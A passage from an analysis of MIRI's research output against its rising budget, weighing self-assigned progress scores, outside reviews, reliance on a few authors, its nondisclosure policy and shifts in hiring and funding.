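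| Embedded world-models | 5 (3) | 5 (5 or 3) | 2 (2) | 1 (3) |
| Robust delegation | 3 (3) | 4 (1 or 3) | 4 (1) | 1 (2) |
| Average of these three | 3.7 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Error tolerance | 1 (3) | 1 (3) | – | – |
| Value specification | 1 (1) | 2 (3) | – | – |
| Subsystem alignment | – | – | – | 2 (2) |
| Other | – | – | – | 2 (2) |

Embedded world-models covers how an agent can form accurate beliefs about a world that contains it, including beliefs about unproved mathematical statements. Robust delegation covers when an agent or a person can trust another system to act for them. Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping the parts of a system from working against the whole.

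The average score for the three areas scored in every year fell from 3.7 to 1.3, while annual spending rose from $1.65 million to $3.66 million. The average of all the scores fell by less, rising from 2.6 in 2015 to 3.0 in 2016 and then dropping to 1.6 in 2018.

MIRI gave two versions of its predictions for 2016. In its review of that year, it said it had expected sizable progress on the problems it later called embedded world-models and limited progress on the main part of robust delegation. A year later, it said it had predicted modest progress, rated 3, on both. These were also its 2015 predictions, so the later version may contain a copying error. The average prediction is 3.0 in both versions, but progress on world-models matched the prediction in the first version and exceeded the one in the second by two points.

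The yearly averages also depend on how results are dated. Garrabrant gave one world-models result a 2 and counted it towards 2017, when Eisenstat found it, although MIRI wrote it up in 2018. Counting it in 2018 would raise that year's average from 1.3 to 1.7.

The scores for 2017 and 2018 cover only public work. This is the most serious limitation, and it is why MIRI warned against judging its overall progress by the 2018 scores. Garrabrant's 2018 predictions for the three areas averaged 2.7, twice the average score. Either private results or disappointing research could explain the entire gap.

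MIRI also didn't explain whether its scores took team size into account. If its researchers expected more from ten people than from three, the same amount of progress would have earned a lower score in the later years.

### Outside judgements of productivity

The investment analyst Ben Hoskin, the donor who objected to MIRI's secrecy in 2018, reviewed AI safety charities each year under the online name Larks. His reviews were the most regular outside comparison of the charities' output with their budgets, and relied on his own judgement of their publications. In 2017 he thought MIRI had not produced "a really heavy-hitting paper like there was last year". He still considered it "basically irreplaceable" if its view of AI risk was correct, because hardly anyone else would do that kind of work. The output of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which had a budget about a tenth the size of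 the larger organisations', especially impressed him.

His assessment of 2017 agrees with the lower score MIRI gave itself for that year. But he looked mainly at published articles and gave less weight to blog posts and events, so his method also became less suitable for assessing MIRI over time.

MIRI's 2018 looks better when judged by the AI Alignment Prize, a competition for published work in the field. Garrabrant won the first round and came second in the next. Kosoy won the third, and Garrabrant and Demski shared first place in the fourth with Alex Turner. MIRI's staff and associates won or shared first place in three of the four rounds while MIRI was giving its public research low scores. These results suggest that the work MIRI still published was good by the field's standards, though the field was small and the results don't show that MIRI was doing more than before.

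Journal publication is a much slower measure of research output. MIRI's list includes three papers published in academic journals in 2019 and 2020, on decision theory, cooperation between programs, and ways of approximating quantities that are too hard to compute. All three were first released in 2016 or 2017, so they can't be used to judge the work of people MIRI hired later.

Any measure of papers per researcher may also be unfair to this kind of work. *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, a donor's response to Open Philanthropy's critical 2016 review, conceded that some of MIRI's writing was unclear and that closer supervision might have helped, but argued that quick progress is much easier when filling in an established field than when laying the foundations of a new one. This argument is a reason not to compare MIRI with a university department, but it does not explain why MIRI's output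 changed from year to year, since its subject was just as new in 2014 as in 2018.

### Whether money bought results, quickly or after a delay

The summer 2015 fundraiser is the best evidence that money could raise research output quickly, because it helped pay the people who developed logical induction about a year later.

The timing counts slightly against this explanation, because MIRI gave its work on world-models the top score for 2015 as well as 2016. Three of the four researchers hired in 2015 joined in the last five months of the year, so much of that year's progress came from existing staff or associates. The money may have helped by letting the associates spend more time on research, but the larger staff can't have been the main cause.

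The public record after 2017 does not fit the idea that higher spending quickly raised research output. Spending rose by 73% in 2018 and 65% in 2019, the two largest increases after 2015, but MIRI's public output in both years was far below its 2016 level. MIRI (2018) considered the recruitment, pay rises and offices that its unexpected donations paid for very valuable. These were not research results, though they might lead to some later.

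A delayed effect is harder to rule out. MIRI (2019) pointed out that years often pass between important results in research of this kind. A new engineer also needs time to learn the subject, and five of the eight researchers MIRI added in 2018 and 2019 joined in 2019.

If results followed funding by roughly a year, as they had with logical induction, the gifts of 2017 and 2018 should have led to some results by the end of 2019, but Soares was still waiting for exciting ones then.

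A delay of three to five years would put the benefits between 2020 and 2023. MIRI published notable theory in that period, including *Cartesian Frames*, infra-Bayesianism and *Finite Factored Sets*. But it had hired Garrabrant in 2015, and Kosoy was already an associate that year. Later donations helped MIRI keep paying them, but the growth those donations funded was mostly in other people's work.

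The list has no papers for 2022 and 2023, when MIRI spent $12.2 million. It has three for 2024 and four for 2025, most of them on how governments might regulate AI or stop its development. None are on agent foundations, so they are not delayed results of the earlier research.

MIRI gave up most of the 2017 projects after about three years, so those projects can now produce results only if someone revives them. This makes a delayed effect of the spending on research output less likely, although someone could always propose a longer delay.

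### Dependence on a few people

Yudkowsky, Fallenstein or Soares wrote or co-wrote 34 of the 51 technical papers on MIRI's list for 2013 to 2017. All three had moved to the private projects, and none of them wrote or co-wrote any of the eight papers listed since.

This is less surprising for 2014, when the three of them were the whole research staff. But they still wrote or co-wrote nine of the 17 technical papers for 2016 and 2017, when the team was two to four times as large. Their departure from public work would have cut the number of papers a good deal even if everyone else had kept publishing at the same rate.

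Garrabrant wrote or co-wrote five of the eight papers from 2018 to 2021. Two of the others came from research associates, Armstrong and Kosoy, and Hubinger wrote the remaining one. Garrabrant, Demski and Hubinger are the only members of MIRI's research staff named on the eight papers, and Hubinger wrote the first of his two before he joined MIRI.

The scores also depend heavily on one line of research. MIRI gave embedded world-models a 5 for both 2015 and 2016, mainly because of the work that led to logical induction. The average of the other two areas is 3.0 for 2015, 3.5 for 2016, 3.5 for 2017 and 1.5 for 2018. The fall between 2016 and 2017 disappears, which suggests that 2017 was a fairly normal year and that 2016 scored higher because of exceptional progress on one idea. MIRI's progress on robust delegation in 2016 also came largely from applying logical induction to self-trust.

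MIRI had little hierarchy, and its mathematicians mostly chose problems according to their own models and judgement, which made this dependence more likely. Someone like Garrabrant was free to pursue an unusual idea, but a new mathematician could not simply take over part of an existing plan.

The explanation that output depended on a few people fits the dates best up to 2017. Its weakness is that those people are easy to identify only afterwards. In 2015 nobody could have known which of the four new researchers would find the central idea. Hiring several people was a reasonable way to improve the odds of finding it, so output can depend on a few people and still respond to money.

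### Results that stayed private

The number of technical papers fell from 11 in 2016 to six in 2017 and two in 2018, as MIRI was adopting a policy of nondisclosure by default. The policy fits the timing of the decline more closely than any other explanation. MIRI also applied it to most of its research outside the new projects.

MIRI certainly had some unpublished results. Soares had his solution to the tiling problem, and in 2018 Eisenstat and Benson-Tilsen had a way of fitting logical induction into ordinary probability theory. MIRI described the second result briefly but had not written it up. MIRI would probably have published work like this a few years earlier.

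The associates are a rough comparison, because they worked on similar mathematics but generally kept publishing. MIRI's list includes a paper by Kosoy from each of 2016, 2017 and 2019, and she and Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020. Her steady output suggests that a capable researcher could still find publishable results in the subject. It is therefore more likely that MIRI's choices about disclosure and staff caused the drop than that the mathematics suddenly became harder. However, Kosoy is only one person, and she had her own research programme.

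The claim that MIRI's total output rose is much harder to support. MIRI's own descriptions of its private work became less hopeful every year from 2018 to 2020. It had strong reason to describe the work favourably to donors, so these admissions are fairly good evidence. The larger team may well have written more code and internal notes than the 2016 team, but it evidently did not produce the breakthrough MIRI had hoped for.

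Between 2013 and 2016, when MIRI was still publishing freely, its spending more than doubled but the number of technical papers did not increase. Nondisclosure also can't explain the lack of growth in those years.

### New money for other work

Much of the growth after 2017 was not meant to produce agent foundations papers, because MIRI was mainly hiring software engineers for its new projects. MIRI's review of 2018 lists roughly 30 public write-ups. Garrabrant and Demski wrote nearly half of them, and the engineers wrote none of those with a named author.

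Little of the growth in MIRI's spending may have reached agent foundations. If Garrabrant, Demski, Eisenstat, Benson-Tilsen and Herreshoff all worked on it full time in 2019, their share of MIRI's costs would be roughly $1.8 million, based on that year's average of $367,000 per researcher. MIRI spent almost the same amount in total in 2016, when agent foundations was its main research. The true 2019 amount is unknown because MIRI did not publish its costs by project. The average also includes engineers' pay and recruiting costs that had little to do with these five people.

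The change of direction therefore explains very well why agent foundations output did not rise with total spending, but it does not fully explain why public output fell. The more direct causes of that fall were the move of three senior authors to private projects and the new disclosure policy. These were all parts of the same decision by MIRI's leaders, who chose the new research, took charge of it themselves, hired engineers for it and kept it private.

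### Lack of money or difficulty of checking

From 2017 onwards, MIRI had ample reserves, and what its research could do next depended mainly on finding suitable people. The clearest evidence that more money would not have helped is from 2021 to 2023, when MIRI had more than ever before but its research leaders were still looking for a direction they believed in.

The case is much less clear for the earlier period. One successful fundraiser helped pay for a group that MIRI could not have employed on its 2013 budget, and that group produced the institute's best-known result within about a year. Money may therefore matter a great deal while an organisation cannot afford to hire the few suitable people it knows, and much less once it has hired them. MIRI's history fits this pattern but contains only one example of each stage.

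Funders could be discouraged if MIRI's research was hard to check, and this could slow the research. According to MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review*, several donors said they disagreed with its disclosure policy or lacked the information to compare it with other charities. MIRI could not tell how much this reduced donations, because the price of ether was also lower than in 2017 and some donors were waiting for it to recover. Open Philanthropy then made its largest grant to MIRI in 2020, and MIRI's spending rose again. The difficulty of checking the research probably affected who paid for it more than how much of it MIRI could afford.

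Researchers may also progress more slowly if they cannot tell whether they are on the right track. In agent foundations, anyone with the right training can check a proof, but a correct theorem may still not help make AI safe. Similarly, a software project could pass its tests even if the overall approach would never lead to a safe AI system. MIRI took about three years to lose confidence in its main project, and even then Soares could not say why it had failed.

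This is some evidence that poor feedback held the research back, perhaps more than a lack of money did. But the evidence comes mostly from brief statements by the people in charge, and a very hard problem would have looked much the same from outside. Outside reviewers might have found a flaw sooner, or they might have been as uncertain as Soares.

MIRI's history isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities, because the institute changed its agenda, disclosure policy and hiring plans within about a year, just as its income more than doubled. It would help to compare MIRI with an institute that did similar research on steady funding and kept publishing, but there wasn't one. Records of how MIRI's staff divided their time between projects, and a dated list of its private results, would at least show whether the larger team got more done.
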